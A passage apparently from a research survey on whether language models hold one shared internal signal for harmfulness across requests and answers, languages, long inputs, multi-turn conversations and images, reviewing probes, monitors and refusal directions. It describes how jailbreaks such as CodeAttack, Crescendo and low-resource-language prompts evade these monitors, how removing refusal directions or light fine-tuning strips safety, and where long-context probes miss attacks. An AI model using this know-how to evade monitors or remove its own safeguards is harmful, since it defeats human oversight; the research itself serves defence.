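The trained models were much harder to attack. A language model rated the answers to four kinds of jailbreak, and the researchers rescaled its ratings to between 0 and 1. The average rating fell from 0.43 to 0.09 in Llama, from 0.63 to 0.13 in Qwen, and from 0.62 to 0.06 in Llama 3.1 70B. In the two smaller models, the ratings fell least for CodeAttack, from 0.35 to 0.29 in Llama and from 0.42 to 0.34 in Qwen, which makes sense if the training had little harm signal to strengthen. Someone with access to the weights could undo the training with about 160 harmful examples.

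Comparing partial versions is more useful for judging whether there is one signal or two. The harm scores below are averages over three of the attacks, and the refusal rates are for XSTest's harmless prompts.

| Training | Llama, harm score | Llama, harmless prompts refused | Qwen, harm score | Qwen, harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 10.9% | 0.63 | 9.1% |
| Examples of refusal | 0.18 | 23.9% | 0.31 | 33.9% |
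| The same, with harmless behavior kept steady | 0.23 | 6.5% | 0.40 | 9.6% |
| With request-side coupling added | 0.12 | 3.9% | 0.15 | 5.7% |
| With answer-side coupling added | 0.11 | 7.8% | 0.22 | 10.4% |
| With both added | 0.12 | 3.5% | 0.17 | 2.6% |

Combining the request and the answer reduced mistaken refusals, mostly in Qwen, but didn't protect better than either alone. One would expect better protection if the two carried separate harm signals, each useful against different attacks.

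CodeAttack should have shown the advantage of answer-side training most clearly, since its requests look harmless. Its score was lower after answer-side training than after request-side training in Llama (0.22 against 0.27), but higher in Qwen (0.33 against 0.27). Each result comes from a single training run with 100 prompts per attack, so differences this small may be noise. The small differences also don't prove that the two signals are the same, because either kind of training could change the model broadly enough to affect both.

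### Answers that drift toward harmful requests

One way to test whether requests and answers share a harm signal is to learn what harm looks like from requests alone and then apply it to answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, did this with four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions to define a harmless region and a harmful region in the activations. They left answers out because models often refuse harmful instructions. As the model wrote its answer, they scored each token by

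$$r_t = d_{\text{harmless}}(h_t) - d_{\text{harmful}}(h_t)$$

where each $d$ is the distance from the activation $h_t$ to the center of a region, adjusted for how widely that region's examples scatter. A higher score means that the activation is closer to harmful requests.

At the end of a jailbreak prompt, the activations often overlapped with the harmless region. They moved toward the harmful region as the answer progressed, while the activations during answers to harmless prompts stayed where they were. Vicuna 7B's activations crossed the researchers' threshold almost immediately, but Llama 2 7B's took more than 37 tokens.

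This is the best evidence that the two kinds of harm share a representation. If they were unrelated, we would not expect harmful answers to move toward a region defined by harmful requests. The low cosines in Qwen don't contradict this evidence, because a detector with a cosine of 0.31 to the relevant direction still picks up 31% of the gap between harmful and harmless answers, and Liu and colleagues strengthened the signal by averaging over eight tokens and eight layers.

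However, the shared part could be the topic. A disguised prompt avoids naming the dangerous subject, but the answer eventually has to name it. The monitor's alarms on harmless prompts suggest that it responds partly to subject matter. On Vicuna, the monitor raised an average of 0.06 alarms per prompt for Alpaca but 0.47 for XSTest's alarming-sounding questions. Some of those alarms may have come from refusals, since Vicuna refused 37% of the XSTest questions even without the monitor, and refusals may produce activations similar to those for harmful text.

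Liu and colleagues report that their system blocks about 95% of attacks, but that figure includes a second check. When the activations trigger an alarm, the model processes the conversation again and classifies the answer as safe or unsafe. Without this check, false alarms on harmless prompts rose from 1.0% to 18.4%, so the drift is useful for flagging answers for review but unreliable on its own. Detection can also be slow. The system caught most kinds of attack after 18 to 33 tokens, but took about 86 for one that nests the request inside layers of fiction.

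### Detecting harm before the model writes it

A monitor would be more useful if it could act before the harmful words appear. *AERIC* (2026) trains one on FineHarm, a dataset that marks the phrase or sentence where an answer becomes harmful. If harm begins at token $o$, the training label for token $t$ is

$$z_t = 1 \quad\text{if}\quad 0 \le o - t \le H$$

and 0 otherwise. The monitor therefore learns to recognize activations within $H$ tokens of the start of harm, whatever the visible text looks like so far.

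The full monitor combines three linear scores. The first predicts upcoming harm. The second detects signs of safe and supportive help, which lower the total. The third compares the current activation with a summary of the prompt's activations, and is trained on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt. This third score is the most relevant here because harm in the request can't explain the difference between two answers to the same prompt.

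The tests used DiaSafety, a set of conversations where safety depends on context, and Harmful Advice, where a recommendation can be dangerous without sounding so. These are the AUROCs with Qwen3 8B:

| Scores used | DiaSafety | Harmful Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Harm ahead | 0.684 | 0.687 |
| Harm ahead and safe support | 0.699 | 0.843 |
| All three | 0.714 | 0.858 |

The full monitor slightly outperformed Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate safety model that reads text as it appears, which scored 0.683 and 0.822 on the two tests. Most of the improvement on Harmful Advice came from recognizing safe support. The same-prompt comparison added 1.5 points on each test, less than the margin of error of about three points either way. This is weak evidence of a harm signal specific to the answer.

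These AUROCs are also weak evidence that the monitor can predict harm, because *AERIC* computes them from the score at the end of the answer. A separate test on openly harmful requests from HarmBench measures how early the monitor reacts. With Qwen3, it flagged 57.5% of answers within eight tokens and 64.4% within 64. Nearly nine in ten of those alarms came within the first eight tokens, when the model would usually have written little more than an opening. The test doesn't show whether the monitor was predicting a harmful answer or detecting the harmful request, because it counts alarms whether or not the answer turned out to be harmful.

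*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) describes a probe that reads the average activation over the first five tokens of an answer and stops the answer if the score is too high. The paper also proposes a useful measure, the detection rate conditional on harm, which is the share of answers the probe flags among those that became harmful, excluding failed attacks. This is the key test of whether the probe generalizes. However, a correction dated November 2026 states that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's experimental results unsupported, so its detection rates are not evidence for or against a signal of harm in the model's own answer.

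The correction does not undermine a theoretical argument about defenses that read one layer and intervene only when the activations look unlike harmless ones. Such a defense will miss any attack whose activations look harmless, even if it checks again at every token of the answer. This is nearly true by definition, but it is a reasonable concern with attacks like CodeAttack, which kept the signal near the harmless range before the answer and produced only a moderate signal during it.

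### Two concepts, or one concept applied twice

These results could mean that a model has two concepts of harm, one for whether the user is trying to do something harmful and one for whether the model's own act, either writing text or calling a tool, is harmful. The low cosines in Qwen fit this reading. The results could also mean that the model has one concept and applies it to both the user's aim and its own act, much as a person can apply the same idea of danger to a plan and a bridge. The drift toward harmful requests that Liu and colleagues observed fits this second reading better.

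Some of the answer-side signal may reflect harm in the request rather than in the answer, because answer tokens can draw on information from the request through attention. This would explain why refusals score so high on the answer-side harmfulness direction, but not the answer-side signal under CodeAttack, where the request produced little harm signal.

The separate weights that Orgad and colleagues found for producing and recognizing harm don't settle the matter, because both readings concern recognition.

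An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by pairing each of two requests with each of two answers on the same topic. One request asks how to clean a bathroom, and the other asks how to make a housemate ill with cleaning products. One answer recommends mixing bleach and ammonia, and the other warns against it. All four combinations involve the same chemicals, so differences in topic can't explain differences between them. With many such sets, researchers could compute a request direction with the answers held fixed and an answer direction with the requests held fixed. As with the matched pairs, they should measure at the end of an added neutral sentence.

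The researchers would then add the request direction to the answer's tokens and ask the model whether following the answer would cause harm. They would also add the answer direction to the request's tokens and ask whether the user meant harm. If the model has one concept of harm, the request direction should make it judge a safe answer dangerous, and the answer direction should make it judge an innocent user malicious. If it has two, each direction should affect its judgment only when added to the kind of text the direction came from. If the model merely carries information about the request's harm forward into the answer, the answer direction should fail to separate dangerous answers from safe ones in new conversations.

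A weak effect from the swap would be ambiguous, because a model might reasonably treat an answer to a malicious user as suspect. The experiment should therefore compare the swapped direction with the native one, at strengths that disturb neutral text equally, and with random directions. This design extends Zhao and colleagues' comparison of token positions within the request.

Researchers should also run the test separately for each kind of harm. Chua and colleagues, Liu and colleagues and *AERIC* all pool their harmful examples, so nobody yet knows whether the model represents a hateful answer and a malicious program as differently as it represents the requests for them.

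## Whether the signal holds across languages

Nearly all the harm directions described so far come from English prompts. A model that represents malware and hate the same way in English might still represent a Swahili request for malware differently. Developers also do most of their safety training in English, so it matters whether the signals this training relies on exist in other languages.

### One refusal direction in 14 languages

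In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Google Translate to translate Arditi and colleagues' harmful and harmless prompts into 13 other languages. These include German, Spanish, Arabic, Thai and Yoruba, a West African language with little digital text for its number of speakers. They tested models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, and used Arditi and colleagues' method to find a refusal direction from the prompts in each source language.

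Removing the English direction made the models answer many more harmful requests in every language. Even in Yoruba, where Gemma 2 9B already answered 57% of them, the rate rose to 87%. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well in the three models the researchers tested them on, with rates near or above 90% in almost every language. Adding the English direction cut Gemma's rate to zero in most languages, but only halved it in Yoruba.

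The researchers think this happens because the directions from different languages are nearly parallel. Some of that similarity may come from the harmful and harmless prompts differing in style, in ways that survive translation, but style can't easily explain the changes in behavior.

If the refusal directions are so similar, why do models answer harmful requests in Yoruba? Wang and colleagues' explanation is that models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English, which leaves the refusal signal weak. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which for each prompt is

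$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where $a$ is the average distance to prompts of the same kind and $b$ the average distance to prompts of the other kind. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0 means that the two kinds overlap.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful requests answered | Llama, separation | Gemma 2 9B, harmful requests answered | Gemma, separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.31 |
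| German | 3.5% | 0.22 | 1.4% | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 | 3.1% | 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 | 56.6% | 0.23 |

Gemma fits the explanation well, since it is also less safe in the languages where separation is weaker, but Llama does not. Llama separates harmful from harmless prompts better in Yoruba than in German, yet it answers 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and under 4% in German. The silhouette score measures how far apart the two groups are, not where they lie. If both groups had shifted toward the harmless end in Yoruba, Llama could still separate them while answering most harmful requests.

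### Languages with less data

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) therefore repeated the experiment with Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia) and Tajik (a close relative of Persian), using only Qwen2.5 14B. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model answered.

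| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 25% | 88% | 92% |
| English | 100% | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Belarusian | 93% | 96% | 90% | 97% |
| Bashkir | 6% | 44% | 72% | 85% |
| Tajik | 33% | 72% | 89% | 92% |

The Belarusian direction behaves much like the English one. The Bashkir direction barely affects English, and removing it made the model refuse *more* requests in Bashkir. Because the model answers most Bashkir and Tajik requests anyway, Ivanova also calculated how much of the remaining refusal each removal eliminated:

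$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $c$ is the share of requests answered. Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably control refusal in any language. That conclusion is too strong for Tajik. By this formula, the Tajik direction removed about 63% of the remaining refusals in Belarusian and 30% in English.

The English row matters more for whether languages have separate mechanisms. Removing the English direction eliminated about 81% of the remaining refusals in Bashkir and 89% in Tajik. If Qwen had a separate refusal mechanism for Bashkir, the Bashkir direction should control it better than the English direction does. But the Bashkir direction may be a bad estimate, because the method uses harmful prompts that the model leans toward refusing, and there can't be many of those in a language where it answers 88% of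 harmful prompts.

### Signals at different depths

At layer 30, where Ivanova extracted the English direction, the Belarusian direction aligns closely with it, while the Bashkir direction has a cosine similarity of about −0.01 with it. But across all the layers, Bashkir's alignment with English peaked at about layers 35 to 40, so the near-zero similarity at layer 30 may not mean that the two are unrelated. Tajik showed a weaker shift toward earlier layers, with a peak at about layers 20 to 25.

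Suppose the English direction at layer 30 is $(5, 0)$, and the Bashkir direction is $(0, 0.5)$ at layer 30 and $(4, 0.5)$ at layer 37. The English direction has a cosine of 0 with the Bashkir direction at layer 30 and 0.99 with the one at layer 37. A researcher who looked only at layer 30 would wrongly conclude that Bashkir has no such signal, when it appears at a later layer.

The same problem affects separation scores. Ivanova's silhouette scores were 0.36 for English, 0.17 for Belarusian, 0.07 for Tajik and 0.05 for Bashkir, but all of them were measured at layer 30, and the two groups might separate better at another layer.

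The peaks also warrant some caution, because the highest of many cosines will be above average partly by chance. The behavioral tests used the standard extraction layer, so it is still unknown whether a Bashkir direction from a later layer would control refusal.

The choice of layer also matters for concepts unrelated to safety. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) trained probes to predict how hard a problem is. Probes on shallow layers transferred well between languages, while probes on deeper layers were more accurate in the language they were trained on but less accurate in others. *OMNIGUARD* (2025) addresses this by training a harm classifier on the layer where a sentence and its translations are most alike, compared with unrelated sentences. This is better than choosing a layer using English alone, but it would still miss a language whose harm signal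 is strongest at another layer.

### Testing harmfulness itself

Wang and colleagues measure refusal more than harmfulness, and so does Ivanova. Both chose their directions for their effect on refusal, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge comes after the model has identified harm. A model could therefore share refusal directions across languages and still have a separate harm signal in each.

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) asked whether models still detect harmful requests in the languages where they fail to refuse them. They tested Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones, including Amharic, Burmese and Swahili.

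A harm direction from the ten high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in the other languages, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most and far above chance in all. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower, so fewer of them reached the range where models usually refuse. A shift like this could explain Llama's results in Yoruba. Adding the direction restored much of the refusal, though it had to be added more strongly in low-resource languages. Aziz and colleagues also found that one or two examples each of harmful and harmless requests in the new language were often enough to set a better threshold.

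Detecting a harmful request did not always make the model refuse it. One system, built with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each language, adds the direction whenever a classifier flags a request. In Amharic, the classifier flagged 84% of harmful requests to Qwen, but Qwen still failed to refuse 52% of harmful requests with the system in place. In Gemma, by contrast, nearly all the remaining failures were requests the classifier had missed.

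Aziz and colleagues chose the layer where removing their direction reduced refusal most, so the direction may partly track refusal as well. Their harmless prompts also came from Alpaca, so differences in style and topic may again account for some of the separation.

### Harder comparisons

*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) shows how much the second complication matters. Balani and Panda trained probes on English and tested them in nine other languages. The easy test compared AdvBench with Alpaca, and the hard test used XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble the harmful ones. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen2.5 7B and for Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model.

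| Language | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| French | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

The probes do well in French and Hindi even on the hard test, but in Amharic they perform close to chance. This seriously weakens the claim that the harm signal carries over fully to every language.

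Balani and Panda checked whether bad translations caused the drop in AUROC by translating the prompts back into English and comparing them with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored about the same on this check, yet in Qwen the AUROC fell by 0.21 between the tests in Telugu, 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese. But the check can miss the kind of error that matters for XSTest. If a program translates the "kill" in "kill a Python process" with the word for killing a living thing, translating it back will probably give "kill" again. The translated prompt might then sound harmful to a speaker of the language, and the probe's score would fall because the prompt was still labeled safe.

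Splitting words into many tokens may also weaken the signal. Qwen uses about eight Telugu tokens for each word of the equivalent English text, and this ratio accounted for roughly half the difference between high- and low-resource languages. But Hindi takes slightly more tokens than Amharic in Qwen and loses far less of the signal, and nine languages are too few to separate these explanations.

Balani and Panda chose the best layer for each test using English alone (in Qwen, layer 13 for the easy test and layer 23 for the hard one), so their experiment would have counted a signal at another layer in Telugu or Amharic as lost. They also say their probes target harmfulness, but the probes read the last token of the chat template, where Zhao and colleagues measured refusal.

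### The strongest evidence for separate signals

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, come closest to claiming that each language has its own harm signal. Native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili corrected machine translations of harmful prompts and then wrote versions that fit the local culture. For each language, the researchers took the difference in means between harmful and safe prompts and calculated how much of the English direction it contained:

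$$\text{retained} = \frac{r_{\text{English}} \cdot r_{\text{other}}}{r_{\text{English}} \cdot r_{\text{English}}}$$

The share retained was below 10% for nearly every combination of language and model. In Qwen2.5, the cosine with the English direction was −0.02 for Swahili and −0.04 for Amharic on the corrected translations. Swahili in Llama was the one clear exception, with a cosine of 0.46 and 27% retained. Cultural rewriting made little difference to the direction. The cosine between the literal and local versions was 0.95 or more, but both used the same safe prompts as a baseline, which raises that figure.

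These results are hard to reconcile with Aziz and colleagues'. A negative cosine means that harmful prompts score lower on average than safe ones along the English direction, while Aziz and colleagues found that harmful prompts scored higher in every language. The choice of layer can't explain the difference in Qwen, because Oppong and colleagues report results from layer 16 and Aziz and colleagues used the adjacent layer 15. The prompts are a more likely cause. AdvBench and Alpaca prompts differ in style, and translation carries that difference into every language, which would help the direction transfer. Oppong and colleagues' cosines depend on the safe prompts in each language being similar in kind to the English ones.

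Models may also fail to understand the requests. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) asked models to summarize, in English, the goals of harmful requests. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered 99.2% of the goals from requests in English, but only 10.0% to 48.4% from requests in four lower-resource languages. A model that doesn't understand a request is unlikely to recognize whether it is harmful. Most of the models in the studies above are in this size range, so a weak harm signal in Amharic may be partly due to poor comprehension of the language.

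Evidence on dialects and informal language is limited. Aziz and colleagues tested their classifiers on IndoSafety, a set of harmful prompts in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau that native speakers wrote or edited. With one example of each kind for calibration, the best classifiers reached a balanced accuracy of about 0.90 in Gemma and 0.89 in Qwen, but only 0.71 in Llama. The harmless prompts were again the easy kind. Most errors involved privacy leaks, misleading information and overreliance on chatbots, so accuracy still depended on the kind of harm after the change of language. None of these studies tested prompts that mix languages, although many bilingual people write that way.

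### Weaker, or separate?

The evidence is mostly against separate refusal mechanisms for different languages. The English direction controls refusal in many languages, including most of the few refusals that Qwen gives in Bashkir and Tajik. The signal does seem to appear at different depths in different languages. It is delayed in Bashkir, but in Tajik it peaks earlier than the English layer. Both observations come from one model.

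High-resource languages seem to share a harmfulness signal, because probes trained on English transfer to French and Spanish even when the harmless prompts look dangerous. The signal is clearly weaker in low-resource languages, as one would expect if the model understands them poorly. A separate signal would be more surprising, because the model would have to recognize harm well in Amharic but in a different way than in English.

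The existing tests can't rule this out, because Balani and Panda trained their probes only on English. Aziz and colleagues compared directions from each low-resource language with the high-resource direction. The high-resource direction usually performed better when there were few examples, but the prompts were easy and the local directions improved with more data. A more informative test would train a probe on well-translated Amharic prompts, with harmful and harmless ones that look alike, at whichever layer works best for Amharic. If that probe succeeded where the English probe fails, the model would have a separate signal for harm in Amharic. If it also performed close to chance, the model probably can't tell those requests apart.

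## Whether the signal holds in long inputs and many-turn conversations

Nearly all the probes described so far were applied to requests of a sentence or two. People also paste whole code repositories into a chat model or talk to it for hours, and if harmfulness is a single signal, it should be present in those inputs too. If long conversations had their own harm direction, the model would represent harmfulness differently depending on the setting, much as it would for different categories of harm on the many-signals view. Most researchers haven't checked this. David and Fomin, for example, tested only single messages and call the extension to conversations a conjecture.

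A detector that works on short prompts can fail on long ones for three reasons. The model may have no harm signal for that text. It may have a signal at only a few tokens, which the detector averages with thousands of harmless ones. The harm may also lie in the conversation as a whole and not in any single message. If averaging causes the failure, the fault is in the detector, and we learn little about the model. A missing signal would be a real problem for the idea that harm has one representation.

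### A harmful request among a million tokens

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This is a hard test because defenders ask similar questions, such as whether code has vulnerabilities. They trained the probes on 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. To test long inputs, they placed harmful requests before, after or between code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

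The simplest probe scores each of the $n$ tokens with the same weights $w$ and takes the mean:

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

The probe that averages scores across tokens missed 13.7% of the short attacks and 99.1% of the long ones. Suppose every token of a harmful request scores 5, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any mean above 0. A 50-token request next to 50 harmless tokens has a mean of 2, so the probe catches it. Among 900,000 harmless tokens, the same request gives a mean of −0.9997, almost the same as the −1 the harmless text would score alone, so the probe misses it.

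An attention probe learns to weight some tokens more than others, but it has the same problem. If it gives each token of the request 20 times the weight of an ordinary token, the request gets 95% of the total weight in the short prompt and 0.1% in the long one.

The obvious remedy is to use the highest score instead of an average. MultiMax, one of the study's new designs, does this for several sets of weights $v_h$ and adds the results:

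$$f = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{j}\,(v_h \cdot y_j)$$

Here $y_j$ is the activation at token $j$ after a small neural network has processed it. Harmless tokens can no longer mask the request, but each one adds a chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million crosses the threshold by accident, a harmless 1,000-token prompt triggers a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token one about 59% of the time.

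The researchers' preferred design is a compromise that computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten neighboring tokens and uses the highest average. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve it, produced a design similar to MultiMax. The harmless conversations in the last column are about security and resemble attacks but never become malicious.

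| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 3.3% |
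| Attention within windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 32.1% | 6.6% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

Comparing the two linear probes gives strong evidence that the signal is present in long prompts and that averaging hides it. The probes are trained in the same way and differ only in how they combine token scores, but the one that averages misses 99.1% of long attacks and the other misses 1.7%. False alarms also rise without averaging, but the windowed probe keeps both kinds of error low without being trained on long prompts. An attention probe trained on long prompts works about as well but takes 22 times as much compute to train.

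In the paper's results, the attention probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts and missed most of the attacks. This contradicts the paper's claim that attention probes overtrigger on long inputs.

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model prompted to classify the text directly, missed 11.4% of short attacks and 55.4% of long ones. Unlike the probe, it doesn't average token scores, so a weaker model may also miss a request because it is surrounded by that much code.

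These long prompts are also easy in one respect, because each contains a complete harmful request in one place. They don't test whether a probe would detect harm spread through the text.

### Attacks that build up over several turns

The new designs helped less with conversations. The windowed probe missed 26.3% of multi-turn attacks, three times its miss rate on short attacks. The probes that missed very few multi-turn attacks, such as the linear probe with a moving average, also flagged most of the harmless conversations about security, so they seem to detect the topic more than the harm.

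Averaging probably explains part of the simplest probe's 63.3%, but the windowed probe should largely avoid that problem. These conversations also become explicitly malicious by the end, so the harm isn't visible only in the conversation as a whole. The probes may simply have had too little to learn from, since training included 41 multi-turn attacks and the thresholds were set on short prompts. The false-alarm rates are also rough, because they are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests the test contained only 61 harmless conversations.

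*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) examines a model's activations during these attacks. The study covers Llama 3 8B and a version with circuit breakers, a kind of fine-tuning that moves the activations for harmful text away from their original directions to interrupt harmful answers. Earlier tests had found that circuit breakers cut the success rate of single-message attacks to 3.8% on average. But Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually, succeeded against them in 54.2% of automated attempts.

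The researchers collected activations from the answers in 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless exchanges, all single-turn, and trained a small neural network to tell which kind of exchange each answer token came from. It correctly classified more than 99% of held-out tokens. That figure may be inflated, because they appear to have split the data by token, which would put tokens from the same answer in both the training and test sets.

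They also projected the activations onto the two directions along which they vary most, to see whether the answers from Crescendo were closer to the harmful or the harmless examples. In the original Llama, those two directions accounted for only 6.7% of the variation, so the classifier gives better evidence.

The main experiment used five successful Crescendo conversations. The researchers kept the final harmful answer fixed and varied how many of the preceding turns the model read before it. As they included more turns, the classifier tended to label fewer of the answer's tokens harmful. The sharpest drop usually came with the first added turn, though not in a conversation about firearms. Replacing the history with a direct harmful request considerably raised the share of tokens labeled harmful.

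Averaging can't explain this, because the classifier scores each token separately. Nor does the result fit the idea that only the conversation as a whole is harmful, since more history should then make the answer look more harmful. The remaining explanations are that the harm signal weakens, or that it changes in a way that a classifier trained on single exchanges can't detect. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier may be detecting some other difference between the training examples and the conversations.

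They then tested whether the model's earlier replies were responsible by preventing the final answer's tokens from drawing on them. In some conversations, including one about drugs, the classifier then labeled more of the answer harmful, so the earlier replies had been making it look safer. In others the effect was much smaller, and the user's messages probably mattered more. Putting the whole history into one user message gave nearly identical results, so it hardly mattered whether the model appeared to have written those replies.

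How harmful the same answer looked depended heavily on the request before it. This fits the earlier suggestion that signals measured in the answer partly reflect harm in the request. By contrast, in the single-message jailbreaks that Liu and colleagues studied, activations drifted toward the harmful region as the model wrote.

### A signal that grows with the conversation

In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) reached a different conclusion by measuring at the end of the user's message instead of in the answer. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with three methods of generating attacks, including Crescendo. They derived harm directions from conversations about 100 harmful goals and 100 harmless goals on matching topics, then tested the directions on other goals.

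The directions separated harmful from harmless conversations better in later turns than in early ones. They worked best when the model saw the full history, and generally did worse when it saw only the latest message or the whole conversation packed into a single message. So a harm signal is present on the request side, and part of it depends on the accumulated conversation, as one would expect if the harm lies partly in the conversation as a whole.

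The evidence is only correlational and has other possible explanations. Husieva and Alvarez point out that later messages may be more openly harmful. Their multi-turn direction was computed by comparing attacks with ordinary dialogues, so it could partly track the style of an attack. Differences in topic may also explain some of the result, because the harmless test goals include finding the Hollywood Walk of Fame.

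The two studies are compatible because a model could represent growing harm in the user's messages while its answer still resembles harmless answers from single exchanges. The detectors also differed. Husieva and Alvarez got their best results with directions extracted from conversations, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their classifier only on single exchanges.

Husieva and Alvarez found that directions from the three attack methods had low to moderate cosine similarities, and those from one method were nearly perpendicular to the others. All three methods pursued the same 100 harmful goals, so the differences must come from how the conversations unfolded rather than the kinds of harm in them. This is a problem for anyone who counts harm signals by measuring the angles between directions.

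### Directions that change meaning

A signal can also be present but point the other way. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a classifier on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. To measure how well it worked at each point in a conversation, they added up the differences between its scores for the true answer $a_i^+$ and the false answer $a_i^-$ to each question $q_i$:

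$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

A negative margin means that false answers score higher overall than true ones. The researchers included training examples in which the user declared an "opposite day", so that the classifier would track facts and not just the answer the model was expected to give.

They then had Gemma read conversations in which a model claims to be conscious or to have spiritual powers. The margin hardly changed for general science questions but became negative for questions on the conversation's subject. Gemma's accuracy on questions about chakras also fell from 77.8% to zero, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. Stories that were clearly fiction had much less effect. When Gemma read an argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed,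 which suggests that the direction depends partly on the role the model is playing.

Lampinen and colleagues did not test harmfulness, but they found that an "ethics" direction reversed on opposite day. They trained it without the opposite-day examples, so it may only have tracked the expected answer. Their steering experiments are a more practical warning, because the same intervention sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation. If harm directions behave like this, a fixed probe could fail on the subject the conversation has been about.

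A little context seems to weaken the signal only slightly. *ALTSTEER* (2026) reports that a detector based on refusal fired on 93.0% of harmful requests sent alone and on 89.5% sent after one harmless exchange about a related topic. Longer text has a larger effect. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) found that the refusal signal for harmful requests in Qwen3 14B weakened as the reasoning before the answer grew from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens, while harmless requests were largely unaffected. Both results concern refusal, which could fade while the harm signal stays strong. *NeuroFilter* (2026), a monitor for privacy leaks, allows for drift in the signal by tracking how activations change from turn to turn.

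### Harm that has to be inferred

Some inputs are harmful only when their parts are combined. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) argues that a detector must read the whole conversation history, because scoring one prompt cannot capture an intention split across several. The model also has to infer the aim from those parts. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that 15 leading models refused less often when they had to infer a harmful aim from a long text than when the request stated it.

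Poor comprehension doesn't seem to be the main reason the models failed to refuse, because they could often piece together harmless information in the same way. More reasoning before the answer improved refusal only to a limited extent. The models may not have registered the harm in a conclusion they had drawn themselves, or they may have registered it and answered anyway. We can't tell which from refusal rates, which are also an unreliable measure in long inputs. In *When Refusals Fail* (2025), some models refused more often as the researchers added padding, perhaps for reasons unrelated to safety.

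## Whether the signal holds for images and video

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. In the usual design, a separate network called a vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, and a small component called a projector converts those vectors into the format of the language model's residual stream. The language model then processes them alongside the text tokens. In Qwen3-VL 8B, a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes 256 visual tokens, one for each 32 by 32 pixel square.

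Safety training on text adjusts only how a model responds to activations that words produce, and a photograph of a weapon may produce quite different ones. *Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) cites earlier findings that projected images land outside the activation region where the language model's safety mechanism responds.

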